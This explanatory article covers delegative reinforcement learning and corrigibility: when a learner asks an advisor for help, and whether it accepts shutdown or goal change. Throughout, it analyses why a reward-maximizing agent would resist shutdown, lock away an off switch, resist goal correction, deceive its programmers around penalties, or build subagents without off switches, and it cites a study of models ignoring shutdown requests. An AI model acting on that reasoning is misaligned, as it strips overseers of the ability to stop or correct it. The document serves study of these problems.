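# Deference during safe learning and acceptance of shutdown or goal change

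## Asking for help, being switched off and being changed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for how well it is doing. Some errors are permanent, and since the 1990s researchers have studied learners that ask for help when they cannot tell whether an action is safe. Such a learner defers less as it gets to know its surroundings. Separate research, mostly in AI safety, concerns machines that let people stop them or change their goals. Both kinds of machine defer to a human, but a learner that asks for help may not accept being stopped or having its goals changed.

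Suppose a robot runs a small chemical store. Its operator has given it one goal, to fill as many orders as it can. On the first morning it comes to a pipe with two unlabelled valves. One feeds the filling line, and the other floods the building and ends all work there for good. The robot can't tell which is which, so it asks the operator to choose, and watches as the operator turns the left valve. Some months later it knows the store well and no longer asks about anything. One afternoon the operator sees something odd on a camera and reaches for the off switch, though the robot hasn't asked for help. The following week the operator restarts the robot and changes its goal to keeping spills to a minimum, even if orders go out late.

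At the valves, the robot used delegation, in which a learner chooses to let somebody else, the advisor, pick its next action. Delegation serves the robot's current goal. The robot decides when to delegate, gets a safe move and some information, and then goes back to filling orders. The operator can use an external switch without being asked, and the robot then fills no more orders. In goal modification, the operator changes the reward or utility function the agent pursues, so the robot keeps running but towards a different end. A robot that ranks its options purely by orders filled has a good reason to accept the operator's choice of valve and, on the face of it, a good reason to avoid being switched off or having its goal changed.

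Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine a machine whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers assume they can restrain it by telling it that they are unhappy. The machine has good reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it might well ask. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

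### Reward, regret and traps

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most reinforcement learning algorithms repeat. The learner observes the state of its environment (the system it interacts with), takes an action, and then observes the next state and a single number called the reward. The reward defines the learner's goal. A policy is a rule that specifies, for every state, which action the learner takes or the probability that it takes each action.

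Regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing its environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it as the total reward that the best policy for the true environment would earn on average, minus the total that the learner earns. If the store robot has a regret of 40 orders, it filled 40 fewer than a robot that knew the store from the start would have. A learner that has to try things out will have some regret, but a good one can keep its regret growing more slowly than its working time, so that its average loss per day approaches zero.

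A trap rules this out. It is a state from which the learner can never recover the lost long-run value, so regret keeps growing in proportion to time. In Kosoy's example, the learner has two actions. In the starting state, action *a* earns a reward of 1 and leaves everything as it was, while action *b* sends the learner to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a mirror-image environment, *b* is harmless and *a* leads to the trap. The learner can't tell which environment it is in until it acts, and either action may trap it.

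Suppose the learner has a working life of 1,000 rounds and picks *a* on its first move with probability *p*. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the original environment and *p* in the mirror image. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and the expected loss in that environment is about 500 rewards or more. Doubling the working life doubles the loss. This holds for every value of *p*, so no algorithm can avoid the loss in both environments.

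Much of the theory assumes this difficulty away. Some proofs assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the learner after each one or ignore past disasters. Kosoy points out that algorithms with sufficiently general episodic guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Such algorithms are tolerable in a video game but useless for a spacecraft or surgery, where a simulation may miss the details that matter.

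The learner can cut its expected loss from about 500 to the small loss from waiting by making one request to an advisor who knows the environment and never picks a fatal action. It delegates its first move, sees which action the advisor takes, and can repeat that action from then on. Kosoy calls the general setting delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), and the DRL algorithm delegates only when it cannot establish that its intended action is safe. In the two-action example, the learner would learn nothing new from a second request. It has become a confident agent, meaning that its remaining uncertainty is too small to make it ask for help or wait for permission.

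The same calculation applies to the off switch. With 600 rounds to go, the confident learner's expected reward is 600 if it keeps working and 0 if the operator switches it off. The formal model in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has an off action that leads to a permanent state with zero reward, and Kosoy's fatal state has the same structure. If only reward counts, being off is a trap. The robot asked about the valves because it avoids irreversible loss, and the same disposition gives it a reason to stop the operator from switching it off. Whether a particular algorithm acts on that reason depends on its details, such as whether its model of the world includes the switch.

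### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues gave the missing property its usual name, corrigibility. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. This involves at least four requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers. And it preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself, so it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

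Delegation is not among the four requirements, so a robot could fail them all while asking about every valve in the building, or meet them without ever asking anything. The phrase "what its creators regard as" makes the programmers' view the test, even where they are mistaken, so a robot that gives way only when it agrees with the operator falls short.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, works with a narrower property, shutdownability: the agent shuts down when people want it to. Some machines have this property only because they are unable to resist. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. Soares and colleagues would not want to rely on this inability in a more capable system. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", and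 they distrust penalties for the same reason. If deception is penalized, an agent that would gain from misleading its programmers will look for ways to influence their beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

The list is hard to satisfy. Soares and colleagues also wrote a five-part version of it for an agent with a shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows that if an agent simply maximizes the discounted sum of one reward function, no choice of that function meets all five parts across a class of environments that offer, among other things, an off action and a way to tamper with the reward.

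### Why resistance is the default

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrates the argument with a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. It should also resist a change to its goal if the change would mean less chess. Neither argument assumes a survival instinct or ill will. Omohundro acknowledges exceptions, such as a robot whose goal is to turn itself off, but does not expect them to matter for most real systems.

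Telling the agent what its makers really meant does not make it accept a change of goal. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes a utility function *U* and learns that its programmers intended a different one, *U\**. The agent judges the proposed change by *U*, and a future devoted to *U\** usually scores poorly on *U*. The store robot may fully understand that the operator now wants fewer spills and still predict that the rewrite will reduce the number of orders filled.

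This depends on how the agent looks ahead. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three planners that can rewrite their own utility functions. A "hedonistic" planner scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so its best move is to adopt one that gives everything the highest score. An "ignorant" planner scores the future by its present function but overlooks that a rewrite would change its later behaviour, so it is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" planner also uses its present function, but it foresees how it would act under a new one. It therefore performs well on its original goal and makes only harmless changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a planner will also resist its designers if they got the goal wrong and want to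 correct it.

How much effort resistance is worth depends on how much it raises the robot's expected reward. Let *V* be the reward the robot expects if it stays on, and let being off count as 0. The operator will press the switch with probability *g* if the robot leaves it alone, and with a lower probability *f* if the robot interferes. Interfering then adds (*g* − *f*) × *V* to the expected reward. If the robot has 600 orders to go, the chance of a press is one in ten, and interfering is certain to disable the switch, the gain is 60 orders. A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore interfere whenever doing so would lose it fewer than 60 orders.

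Thornley proves a version that covers not only maximizers of expected utility but any agent that meets six conditions, including transitive preferences, planning at least one step ahead, and indifference to having tampered with the button in itself. Such an agent reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and reliably tries to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. An agent with no preference either way would be ideal, but a second theorem shows that this is hard to achieve. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer among lives of equal length. If its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what other options are available, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short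 life and a long one. The problem is worse with more patient agents, because they will give up more now to influence the button later.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the premise about goals in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent can abandon its goal without any failure of means-end rationality, because by the time it neglects the goal it no longer has it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper responds with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic says her mistake happens when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and is choosing something that will defeat it. This reply seems decisive for a realistic planner in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, which evaluates future outcomes with its current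 utility function, but it leaves open whether every capable agent has to be a planner of that kind.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a different objection. An agent may have several goals, and these could include a respect for human wishes that outweighs staying on. A request also changes the situation. Thorstad's dog, left to himself, would eat something foul he picked up on a walk, but he drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may end badly. Thorstad's main target is the claim that agents would resist shutdown on the way to an existential catastrophe, and it is fair to ask for further premises to support that claim. The objection has less force for the store robot, because its goal gives no weight to what the operator wants, and the operator's hand on the switch is no evidence about how many orders it could fill. A designer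 might, however, add respect for the operator's wishes to the robot's goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the general claim that most goals favour gaining and keeping power, including self-preservation. But the claim is hard to use for prediction, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Prediction is easier for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent shutdown requests to seven current models in the middle of tasks and found overall non-compliance rates between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the setting.

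### Four questions

Hudson (2025) remarks in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a shutdown can be thought of as a goal update, and a goal update as a shutdown followed by replacement with a different agent. But judged by the agent's current goal, one can be much worse than the other. If the store robot's new goal is to fill the same orders slightly more slowly, it loses little by its old goal, whereas it loses everything if it is switched off. Turning a paperclip maximizer into a minimizer, an example Tarsney uses, may be worse by the old goal than having no machine at all. An agent could therefore accept shutdown and resist a goal change, or the reverse.

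Hudson gives three reasons why an operator might want to change an agent's goal. First, the goal may contain a mistake, as when optimizing for users' approval made models sycophantic. Second, the agent may have learned a sound goal wrongly, or may apply it badly in unfamiliar situations. Third, people may come to want something else. None of these reasons requires the agent to be uncertain. For example, a robot can know every valve in the store and still have the wrong goal.

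So a design's rule for asking leaves most of the matter open, and four questions bring out the rest.

1. What makes it hand over control? For the store robot the cause is doubt about which actions lead into traps. In other designs it is doubt about what the human wants, or a feature of the goal itself. A cause that disappears with learning supports deference only for as long as the learning lasts.

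2. Once confident, does it accept an external switch? Acceptance means that the agent stops when the operator uses the switch, and until then leaves it in working order and under the operator's control. An agent that contrives to get itself switched off has taken the decision away from the operator too.

3. Does it accept goal modification? Here the agent must let the change through even though the change may score badly by the goal it has now. It must also not hide behaviour that would prompt the operator to make one.

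4. Do its successors inherit the answers? A successor is a subagent the agent builds, or a modified version of the agent itself. If the store robot writes the software for a second machine and leaves out the off switch, the operator can stop the first machine and not the second.

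## How a delegative learner works and why its requests stop

The rule by which Kosoy's delegative learner hands over control fits into a few lines of pseudocode, so one can trace exactly when the learner asks for help, what it learns from each request and why it asks less and less. Kosoy described the algorithm in a paper for a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its notice *New paper* (2019) that the larger aim is to understand learning systems that have a human in the loop and come with formal guarantees. MIRI acknowledges that the models still make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions".

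### One extra action

Kosoy models the robot's surroundings as a finite Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states and actions, a starting state, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. The present state and the robot's action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the robot reached the present state.

Kosoy adds a delegation action, written ⊥, to the robot's ordinary actions. When the robot picks it, the advisor's action has the same effect as if the robot had taken it. The robot then observes the new state and the advisor's action, but doesn't learn why the advisor chose that action or what the advisor nearly did instead. Delegating carries no penalty of its own because the reward depends only on the state, so the robot loses reward only if the advisor's action is worse than the one the robot would have taken.

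The robot works for an endless series of rounds, but later rewards count for less. A reward *n* rounds away has weight *γ*ⁿ, where the discount *γ* is slightly below 1. In effect the robot plans over a horizon of about 1/(1 − *γ*) rounds, which is 10,000 when *γ* is 0.9999. Kosoy scales the rewards so that a perfect score in every round totals 1, which makes a regret of 0.1 a tenth of that total.

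The robot starts with a list of *N* hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and gives them all the same probability. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The robot knows the reward function, which is the same under every hypothesis. In the earlier setting of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, only the advisor knows the reward.

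### The sane advisor

Kosoy calls an advisor sane if it meets two conditions in every state. First, it takes only actions that preserve the best attainable long-run value, so it never enters a trap. Second, it takes at least one long-run optimal action with probability greater than some fixed number *ε*.

"Long-run" refers to the limit in which *γ* approaches 1 and the horizon grows without end. A long-run optimal action is one that is best for every *γ* close enough to 1. Suppose the operator sends a drum to the wrong bay, and the robot needs 50 rounds to fetch it back. The robot loses at most 0.5% of a 10,000-round horizon and 0.00005% of a horizon of 100 million rounds, and the loss disappears in the limit. If a flood ends all work, the robot loses nearly everything over either horizon. A sane operator may therefore make recoverable mistakes, such as misplacing drums, but may not flood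 the building.

A sane advisor can still perform badly. If *ε* is 0.05, the operator may pick the best action only one time in fifteen and waste time the other fourteen. But a sane advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap when a safe one is available. An operator who turns the flood valve even once in a million tries is not sane if the other valve was safe.

Kosoy introduced this standard two years before the workshop paper. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had required an advisor who was more likely to take the optimal action than any other action. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), the agent can see the reward and a sane advisor is enough, but the guarantee is somewhat weaker. Ignoring constants, the loss over *n* rounds grows as *n*^(3/4) instead of *n*^(2/3), or about 32,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds.

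The 2017 post also allows for corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the advisor are no longer reliable. Kosoy treats each corrupt state as a dead end with zero reward, which makes it a trap. The advisor must never lead the agent from a sound state into a corrupt one, a requirement Kosoy calls unrealistic for humans. The requirement also makes the model unsuitable for studying an AI whose job is to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe alone.

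The theorem covers environments with traps, which are states the agent can enter but not leave. A reader of the post, michaelcohen, suspected that it applied only to environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Such environments contain no traps, so the theorem would have been pointless. The suspicion came from a step in the proof that drops all states the agent can't reach from the start, but that step keeps every trap the agent could fall into.

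### The rule for asking

The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, an established method in which a learner repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Kosoy adds a check before each action and a threshold *η* for dropping unlikely hypotheses. The robot follows these steps.

1. At the start of each interval of *T* rounds, it draws one hypothesis, using its current probabilities. It adopts a plan that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. The plan contains only actions that, under the same hypothesis, the advisor takes with a probability above *ε*.

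2. In each round, it looks up the planned action for its present state. It then goes through all the surviving hypotheses and checks whether there is one under which the advisor would never take that action in that state. If there is, the robot delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.

3. After the round, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The evidence is the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.

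4. It strikes out every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below *η* and scales up the rest so that they add to 1.

Sometimes the robot rules out the hypothesis it drew, which leaves it without a plan. Until the next interval, it takes any action that the advisor might take under every surviving hypothesis, and it delegates if there is no such action.

The algorithm counts an action as safe if the advisor might take it, and never directly tests whether the action leads into a trap. The robot looks up what each hypothesis implies about the advisor, which it can do without consulting the advisor. The inference from "the advisor might do this" to "this is not a trap" is valid only because the advisor is sane under every hypothesis on the list.

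If the advisor is not sane, the check can fail badly. It tests only whether the operator has any chance of taking an action, so an action the operator would take once in a billion rounds passes as easily as one the operator takes every day. Suppose the true hypothesis gives the operator a one-in-a-billion chance of turning the flood valve. That hypothesis then no longer blocks the action, and if the robot draws a false hypothesis under which turning the valve is the best choice, it may turn the valve without asking.

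The check also rules out some harmless actions. If the operator never uses a certain shortcut, the robot won't use it either, as long as the robot hasn't discarded the true hypothesis. The robot loses little over a long horizon, because a sane advisor takes at least one optimal action now and then, and the robot can take it every time.

### A ramp and a lift

Suppose the robot has to take drums to the loading bay, using either a fast ramp or a slow lift. It gives a probability of 50% to each of two hypotheses. In the first, the ramp is sound, and the cautious operator uses it for one drum in five. In the second, the ramp is weak and will collapse under the first load, permanently blocking the only way out of the building, and the operator always uses the lift. The robot's threshold is 10%.

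When the robot draws the weak-ramp hypothesis, it plans to use the lift. The operator might use the lift under either hypothesis, so the robot goes ahead without asking. When it draws the sound-ramp hypothesis, it plans to use the ramp. The operator would never use the ramp under the weak-ramp hypothesis, so the robot delegates.

If the operator then takes the ramp, the robot knows that the ramp is sound and never has to ask about it again. If the operator takes the lift, the probability that the ramp is sound drops only from 50% to 44%, because a cautious operator would probably have used the lift even if the ramp were sound. After ten requests in which the operator chooses the lift, the probability is 9.7%, and the robot discards the hypothesis that the ramp is sound and uses the lift from then on. The robot therefore asks at most ten times, and between four and five times on average if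 the ramp is sound.

The robot can wrongly avoid a sound ramp. Even when the ramp is sound, there is an 11% chance that the operator will choose the lift ten times in a row. The robot then uses the slow route forever, which takes longer but does not end its work.

An error in the other direction would be fatal. Suppose that a weak ramp sheds dust on half of all days and a sound one never does, and that the robot has no drums to move for the first four days. A weak ramp has a 1 in 16 chance of shedding no dust on those days. If that happens, the probability of the weak-ramp hypothesis falls to 1 in 17, or about 6%, so the robot strikes it out and drives onto the ramp on the fifth day without asking.

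Kosoy deliberately accepts this possibility so that the agent can take calculated risks. Without the threshold, a single far-fetched hypothesis under which the advisor would avoid an action could keep the robot asking about that action until the evidence refuted the hypothesis outright. The threshold can lead the robot to strike out the true hypothesis, but the probability of this, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most *η* × (*N* − 1), which is 10% for the ramp.

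### The guarantee on regret

Kosoy proves that the learner's regret is small whichever hypothesis is true, provided that *γ* is close enough to 1 and the designer has chosen *η* and *T* well:

regret < *C* × *Ξ* × (1 − *γ*)^(1/4), where *Ξ*⁴ = *N*⁶ × ln *N* × (1/*ε* + *A*) × (*t* + 1)

Here *C* is a constant that is the same for all problems, *A* is the number of ordinary actions, and *t* measures how much harm a nonfatal mistake can do, averaged over the hypotheses. The regret shrinks as the horizon lengthens because one factor, the fourth root of 1 − *γ*, approaches zero.

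The fourth root comes from balancing four kinds of loss. The robot loses something whenever it changes plans between intervals, so longer intervals help, but they also keep it longer on a plan that may suit a false hypothesis. A lower threshold makes the robot less likely to strike out the true hypothesis, but it also leaves more hypotheses that can trigger a request, and Kosoy's proof treats an interval containing a request as if all its reward were lost. All four losses shrink together if the threshold *η* shrinks as the fourth root of 1 − *γ* and the interval length *T* grows at the inverse rate.

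The designer has to make these choices in advance because they depend on the discount. A robot set up for a horizon of 10,000 rounds does not gain the guarantee for 100 million rounds by running longer.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) compare this result with a later guarantee of their own. They note that Kosoy's learner can approach optimal reward even with a suboptimal advisor, but that it has to compute Bayesian probabilities for all its hypotheses, which is intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite list of them. They seem to be mistaken in describing Kosoy's regret bound as proportional to the number of states. That number does not appear in the formula, and Kosoy leaves bounds of that kind to future work.

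The number of hypotheses appears in the formula, raised to a high power. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions, an *ε* of 0.1, *t* at its lowest possible value of zero, and the unspecified constant *C* set to 1, *Ξ* is about 3,100. Regret can never exceed 1, so the formula is informative only if the horizon is longer than about 90 trillion rounds, which is almost three million years at one action per second. The algorithm may do much better than its worst-case guarantee, but a hundred hypotheses is very few for a real building with a real person in it. The theorem is best read as a proof that such learning is possible in principle, not as a forecast of how any actual robot would perform.

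The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the list contains the true hypothesis, which includes the exact probability with which the operator would take each action in each state. If the list contains only approximations, the theorem does not apply.

### Why the requests run out

A request can happen in two situations, and in both of them the robot can expect to learn something.

Usually the robot has a plan. The hypothesis it drew still has a probability of at least *η*, and under that hypothesis the advisor takes the planned action with a probability above *ε*. But under another hypothesis, also with a probability of at least *η*, the advisor never takes that action. The two hypotheses therefore predict different behavior, and the robot will see which one fits better when the advisor next acts.

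Occasionally the robot has no plan, and every action is one the advisor would never take under at least one surviving hypothesis. Whatever the advisor then does, the robot can immediately rule out at least one hypothesis.

Kosoy measures what the robot still has to learn by its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For *N* equally likely hypotheses the entropy is ln *N*, the natural logarithm of *N*, and it is zero when only one hypothesis remains. Each request reduces it on average by at least an amount proportional to *η* × *ε*. Since entropy can't fall below zero, the expected number of requests is at most roughly

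ln *N* / (*η* × *ε*)

This expression does not depend on how long the robot runs, so once the designer has fixed the threshold, the robot can make only a limited number of requests. For the ramp, with *η* and *ε* both at 0.1, the precise version of Kosoy's formula gives a limit of about 180 requests, far more than the robot can need, which is at most ten.

The calculation assumes that the true hypothesis is still on the list. Kosoy first proves the result for an imaginary version of the problem, in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis to the learner whenever its probability falls below the threshold. In that version the learner never enters a trap by its own action. The real learner gets no such signal, so Kosoy then adds the small probability that it discards the true hypothesis. The final result therefore limits the chance that the number of requests will exceed any given figure.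 That chance never quite drops to zero, because a learner that has discarded the true hypothesis may behave differently. If later observations contradict every hypothesis it has left, the algorithm may do anything. Kosoy suggests, as one option, returning to equal probabilities.

The designer lowers the threshold for longer horizons, so the total number of requests rises, but only as the inverse of the fourth root of 1 − *γ*. The following figures omit all constants, so they show only how the quantities scale.

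| | 1 − *γ* = 10⁻⁴ | 1 − *γ* = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10,000 rounds | 100,000,000 rounds |
| Threshold *η* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Length of an interval | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
| Requests | 10 | 100 |
| Requests as a share of the horizon | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Regret | 0.1 | 0.01 |

When the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the number of requests grows only tenfold. The learner with the longer horizon is more cautious in one sense, since it keeps considering a hypothesis until its probability falls below 1%, rather than 10%. But it spends a far smaller fraction of its time under guidance.

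The result limits the number of requests but not their timing. The robot might work for two years without asking anything, then ask during its first hard frost if the surviving hypotheses differ about what the operator would do with a frozen pipe. It can also stop asking before it knows the whole truth. Two hypotheses can both survive forever without causing a request, as long as under each of them the advisor might take all of the robot's planned actions. The robot is a confident agent when its remaining doubts no longer affect what it may do.

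Kosoy shows that a robot would lose the guarantee if it delegated every action to stay safe. Suppose there are ten equally safe filling machines, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the others nothing, and an operator who picks among them at random. This operator is sane for any *ε* below a tenth. A robot that always delegates earns 0.1 per round on average, so its regret is 0.9 however long its horizon. To bring its regret towards zero, as the theorem requires of a successful learner, the robot has to find the best machine and then use it without the operator.

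### What makes it hand over control

Kosoy's learner delegates to protect its expected reward when it is uncertain which actions the advisor would rule out. The program always checks for this uncertainty, rather than calculating each time whether asking is worthwhile, and Kosoy included the check because it keeps regret low. Nobody in the model can change the reward function that defines regret. Neither the check nor regret depends on what the advisor would like to happen.

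In the model, the advisor's behaviour affects what happens next only in rounds when the learner chooses ⊥. The advisor then makes one move, and the learner chooses again in the next round. The model gives the advisor no way to step in without a request or to keep control for longer. So the theorem guarantees good performance with few requests, but it gives the advisor no standing authority over the learner.

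This is easy to overlook while the robot is still learning, because it asks often and then does what the operator does. But it treats the operator's choices as evidence about the store. Suppose the ramp turned out to be sound, and in the second year the operator comes to dislike the noise of drums rolling down it. The robot no longer asks about the ramp, so the operator has no chance to choose the lift. Even if the robot did ask and saw the operator choose the lift, it would have no hypothesis under which the noise mattered to its reward, so it would keep using the ramp.

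## Switching off a delegative learner

A robot that treats the operator's choices as evidence about the store may still help the operator switch it off if it could learn from those choices that its goal is better served with the robot off. Kosoy makes this argument in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). The argument depends on how much reward the designer assigns to the time after a shutdown.

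### What being off is worth

Most of that essay concerns agents that pursue something they cannot see. In one of Kosoy's examples, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save somebody in Africa, but she usually doesn't see the result. Such an agent does not observe its reward in every round, but it can estimate the reward by running an experiment, which may require giving something up. A dead agent can't run experiments, so Kosoy has to treat death separately.

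The simplest way to model the agent's death is to give it a special observation that it always receives after death and never before. All deaths then look the same to the agent, and because its reward may depend only on what it could observe, they must all earn the same reward. Kosoy objects that this rules out sensible self-sacrifice. A bodyguard robot may have to stop bullets with its body, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the person it protects gets away. Another option is to model the agent as a "ghost" that keeps observing the world after shutdown but can no longer affect it. Kosoy thinks this approach is too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour.

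A more flexible approach allows many dead states, which look alike to the agent but can have different rewards. The agent can't find out by trial which of them it would end up in. Kosoy pointed out in 2018 that an agent observing its own destruction has no chance to use what it learned. The agent could pick the plan with the highest expected reward across all its hypotheses, but it would have no guarantee on regret, and the calculation may be infeasible. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the same research programme, Kosoy notes that just approximating the best such plan is NP-hard in environments with traps, even if the agent has only a few simple hypotheses, so there is probably no efficient general method.

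Kosoy's other suggestion is to combine the dead states with delegation, so that an advisor supplies the knowledge that the agent cannot gain by experience. The advisor needs to know how the world would go on without the agent. In 2018 Kosoy had proposed that a dead state's reward should correspond to the expected utility of the universe after the agent is gone. If the store robot's reward counts all the orders the store fills, whoever fills them, being off could be worth nothing or a great deal, depending on how many orders the store would fill without the robot.

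Kosoy writes that death is usually a trap. It isn't always one, because a state is a trap only if the agent loses long-run value by entering it. The robot can't undo its own shutdown, but the shutdown is not a trap if the store does at least as well without the robot.

### The claim and its conditions

Kosoy briefly claims that "a DRL agent will assist with its own shutdown" if the advice fits an admissible reward function that recommends shutting the agent down, so that the advisor shuts it down when it delegates. Kosoy does not define "admissible" at this point, but it seems to describe a reward function that meets the assumptions of the setting and that the agent still considers possible.

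Kosoy's agent accepts shutdown only if it still thinks shutdown might be the better choice by the standard of its own reward, and only if it lets the advisor choose an action. Soares and colleagues ask for more, since they want a corrigible agent to cooperate with whatever its creators regard as a correction. If an operator wants the robot off because it frightens the neighbours, that gives Kosoy's agent no reason to accept unless it has a hypothesis under which the neighbours' fear affects the store's orders.

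Kosoy adds that subagents inherit the property. Creating a subagent may be irreversible, so the advisor has to vet it. The store robot would therefore ask before writing the software for a second machine, but only until it has learned that the operator might write such software too. The vetting is also limited by the operator's ability to tell from the software whether the second machine can be switched off.

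Kosoy goes on to speculate that human self-sacrifice works in a similar way. People who die for their families or for a greater good may be heeding what others have taught them about the value of a world without them. On this account individuals can sensibly sacrifice themselves, but humanity as a whole cannot, because it has nobody to advise it. (Kosoy makes an exception for other minds with which humanity could find common ground.)

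The essay contains no theorem about this, but Kosoy lists the assumptions a theorem would need: death is permanent, a dead agent's actions have no effect, and dead states can have any reward. While the agent is alive, its reward must depend only on things it could observe, and the agent must have a safe way to estimate that reward. Kosoy thinks it plausible that a regret bound would follow, and leaves the proof to future work.

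That proof does not seem to have appeared. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still lists traps among the open problems, and none of its eighteen research directions combines delegation with the death of the agent. Kosoy's interest in the topic also appears to have faded. The overview describes corrigibility as "a not especially natural concept" and therefore hard to formalize. Kosoy is relatively pessimistic about approaches that depend on it, but allows that some weak versions may be feasible. So the claim about shutdown remains an informal argument, though simple cases of it fit the theorem in Kosoy's workshop paper and can be worked out by hand.

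### A robot that cannot tell whether it should be off

Suppose the store robot's reward in each round is the fraction of the day's orders that the store fills, which is 0.6 when the robot is working. The robot has two hypotheses about what will happen if it is off. Under the closure hypothesis, the store shuts for good and the reward stays at 0. Under the replacement hypothesis, the operator brings in a newer machine and the reward rises to 0.9. Kosoy does not discuss this example, and what follows is an inference from the definitions and the algorithm.

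The hypotheses in Kosoy's theorem all share one reward function, so they can differ on where an action leads but not on how much a state is worth. The example therefore needs two off states, one worth 0 and one worth 0.9, and the robot doesn't know which it would reach by shutting down.

First suppose that the designer has fixed the value of being off at 0, so that closure is the only possibility. Shutting down is then a trap, because it replaces 0.6 with 0 forever. An operator who has any chance of choosing it doesn't count as sane, and the theorem doesn't cover a robot with such an operator. The robot itself never plans to shut down and never asks whether it should. The operator can still shut it down, but only by waiting until it asks about something else, such as a valve, and using that move to switch it off.

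If the designer leaves the value open and gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, a robot without an advisor would calculate that being off is worth 0.45 on average. This is less than the 0.6 it gets from working, so it would keep working. If the replacement hypothesis is true, the robot loses 0.3 in every round and can never discover the mistake from what it sees while working.

The robot can do better with an advisor. Suppose the operator would always keep it working if closure is true and always shut it down if replacement is true. This operator is sane under both hypotheses. Whichever hypothesis the robot draws, the operator would never take the robot's planned action under the other, so the robot delegates in the first round. The operator then either shuts the robot down, and the store fills 0.9 of its orders, or keeps it working, which reduces the probability of the replacement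 hypothesis to zero, and the robot goes back to work. On average the store fills 0.75 of its orders, which is 0.15 more than it would without the request.

This illustrates Kosoy's claim. The robot gives the operator the chance to switch it off, does not try to influence the choice, and loses nothing by its own standard. If the operator keeps it running, however, it has no reason to offer that chance again. Closure is now the only hypothesis left, and the robot is in the same position as if its designer had fixed the value of being off at 0.

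The robot can also reach that position by mistake. Even if the replacement hypothesis is true, a sane operator does not have to shut the robot down at once, because a few more rounds of work make almost no difference over a long horizon. Suppose that under this hypothesis the operator would shut it down on only half of the requests. Each time the operator keeps the robot working, the odds of replacement fall by half, and after four such answers its probability is 6%. With a threshold of 10%, the robot then discards the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of four such answers is 1 in 16. The robot then keeps working at 0.6, and no later evidence can bring the hypothesis back, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

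The opposite error makes the robot too willing to shut down. Suppose that before asking anything, it sees a crate in the yard, an observation twenty times as likely under replacement as under closure. The probability of closure falls to 5%, so the robot discards that possibility, makes a plan to shut down and carries it out without asking. If the crate doesn't contain a replacement, the store closes. Even if the robot is right, it has made a decision that the operator might have wanted to make.

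### The operator reaches for the switch

Now suppose the robot has discarded the replacement hypothesis and works with confidence. The operator decides to turn it off and walks towards a switch in a cabinet on the wall. The operator will press the switch unless the robot locks the cabinet. Kosoy does not discuss an external switch, but the algorithm determines what the robot does if the robot's model of the store includes the cabinet.

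Under its usual check, the robot may lock the cabinet without asking only if the operator might do the same under every surviving hypothesis. If even one rules this out, the robot can at most delegate, and the operator will then leave the cabinet open and press the switch.

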